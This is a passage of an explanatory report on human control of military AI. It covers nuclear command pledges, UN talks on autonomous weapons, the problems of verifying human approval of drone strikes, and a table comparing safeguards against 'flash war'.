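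Scharre had earlier called a statement like this a very low bar, since he had never heard a serious American analyst argue for anything else. The promise was therefore easy to make and changed little in practice. It would matter more coming from states with a stronger reason to automate. Horowitz lists the United States, China, Britain and France as having made such statements, but not Russia. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. North Korea, which may have the strongest reason to automate, has written an automatic response into its law.

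In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a Mexican resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). Such resolutions are not binding, though they can make it embarrassing for a state to automate a launch. Only nine states own nuclear weapons, so the size of the vote is little evidence of how safe those weapons are.

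In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi appear to have agreed on human involvement in military decisions beyond those on nuclear weapons. Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report of 20 November in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, with Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control but not mentioning military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how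 the pledge will work.

Much depends on what counts as a "major" operation, because a flash war could begin with something as small as one drone jamming another. By the time the exchange grew into a major operation, software might have made all the important decisions. Bessent also said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, which would cover the jamming, but he didn't define involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions are reserved for people, commanders may come to rely on the machine's recommendations under the pressure of war.

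### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, a group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

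News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument. But the convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed an early move to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. These states are among those that would give up the most, since they have advanced weapons programmes and expect to fight opponents who may ignore a ban. Campaigners could take the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but a treaty without the main military powers wouldn't stop their drones from fighting each other.

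The talks would also address a flash war only indirectly, because the experts' mandate is about applying international humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that protects civilians and limits suffering. If Aldian and Brevanese drones shoot at each other over an empty valley, they may start a war without breaking any of those rules. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict. That would help more, because two forces reacting to each other are hard to predict, but a country could argue that the ban doesn't cover its drones because each one is predictable by itself.

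### What an inspector can see

Even a binding rule on human approval would be hard to check. Under New START, an American inspector could go to a Russian base and count the warheads on a missile. A similar inspection of a drone would not establish whether a human approves its actions, because the same drone can run software that waits for an operator or software that doesn't, and its owner can switch between them overnight.

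An observer can sometimes show that no person approved a drone's shot. If the drone fires a tenth of a second after its radar detects a target, nobody could have approved the shot in that time. If it keeps choosing targets after someone has jammed its radio link, it isn't waiting for an operator's permission. Inspectors can therefore catch some violations of a rule requiring human approval, but they can't confirm that anyone is complying, because a drone that takes five seconds to fire may have asked an officer or its software may simply have waited.

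Software offers partial solutions. Aldia could give Brevan a digital fingerprint of its approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector could then confirm that a drone in the hangar carries the approved version without reading any secrets. But someone both sides trust would still have to read the program to confirm that it requires approval, and Aldia could install a different one after the inspection. Aldia could also keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, showing who approved each strike and when, and open the relevant ones after an incident. That would help settle a dispute over who fired first, but it would also expose what Aldia's sensors can detect.

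A video of an officer pressing a button after 20 seconds proves that a person was present, which is all that many proposed rules require, but it can't show whether the officer was thinking. Preventing a mistaken war depends on the quality of human judgement, which is the hardest part for an inspector to observe.

Scharre suggests more modest steps that don't depend on inspection, such as a country telling other states how it tests new weapons and reviews their legality. A government could fake these disclosures too, but it would have to keep its story consistent for years and in front of many people.

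### What is worth doing even if the other side cheats

Verification matters less for a measure that a country would want anyway. Brevan gains from testing its software, labelling its intelligence and being able to explain its accidents, whatever Aldia does. Confidence-building measures rest on this idea, since even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

In the earlier comparison of alarm rules, a government with a 75% threshold did best to wait for a second sensor whatever Aldia did, so it can follow the two-alarm rule without trusting Aldia. For a government with a 50% threshold, the rule is safe only if Aldia follows it too. Forces that would survive an attack raise the threshold, so they can let a government adopt the rule without verifying that Aldia is following it. This is a reason to work on those forces first, even though they are the most expensive item on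 the list.

This reasoning fails for weapons that fight each other. A drone that needs no approval has the advantage over one that does, whether or not the rival keeps its promise. Aldia can still limit the damage on its own by keeping its drones away from Brevan's radars and its replies small, but this restraint weakens it in the fighting, and Brevan benefits if it cheats. Flash war is therefore the danger for which rivals most need an agreement, and also the one for which compliance would be hardest to check.

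The table sets each safeguard against the pathway it mainly addresses.

| Safeguard | Pathway it addresses | Useful if the rival cheats? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of strikes | Flash war; false alarms | Partly, but it slows its owner | US policy requires "appropriate" judgement, not approval of each strike |
| Limits on place and time | Flash war; strikes on nuclear-related sites | Partly | In US weapons policy; no treaty |
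| Automatic pauses | Flash war | Only in part | No agreement between rivals |
| Source labels and second checks | Action on false intelligence | Yes | No single US military rule for AI-made information |
| Testing for escalation | Advice that favours escalation | Yes | Research exists; no public US requirement |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Fear of losing by waiting | Yes | Some states have them; New START has expired |
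| Hotlines | Misread accidents and signals | Yes, if the rival answers | Several exist; US–China military memorandum agreed in principle |
| US–China AI incident channel | Misread acts by autonomous systems | Partly | Agreed in September; staffing and thresholds not public |
| Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Clashes between machines; misread accidents | Partly | Proposal only |
| Political Declaration | Poorly tested or misused AI | Yes | About 60 endorsers, without China or Russia; not binding |
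| Biden–Xi statement | Launch by a machine | Yes | Political promise; does not cover warning software |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Major operations started by a machine | Unclear | Reported by Bessent; in no written statement |
| UN resolution on nuclear command | Launch by a machine | Little effect either way | Passed; not binding |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Flash war, indirectly | Little | Experts to report in 2028; legal form undecided |
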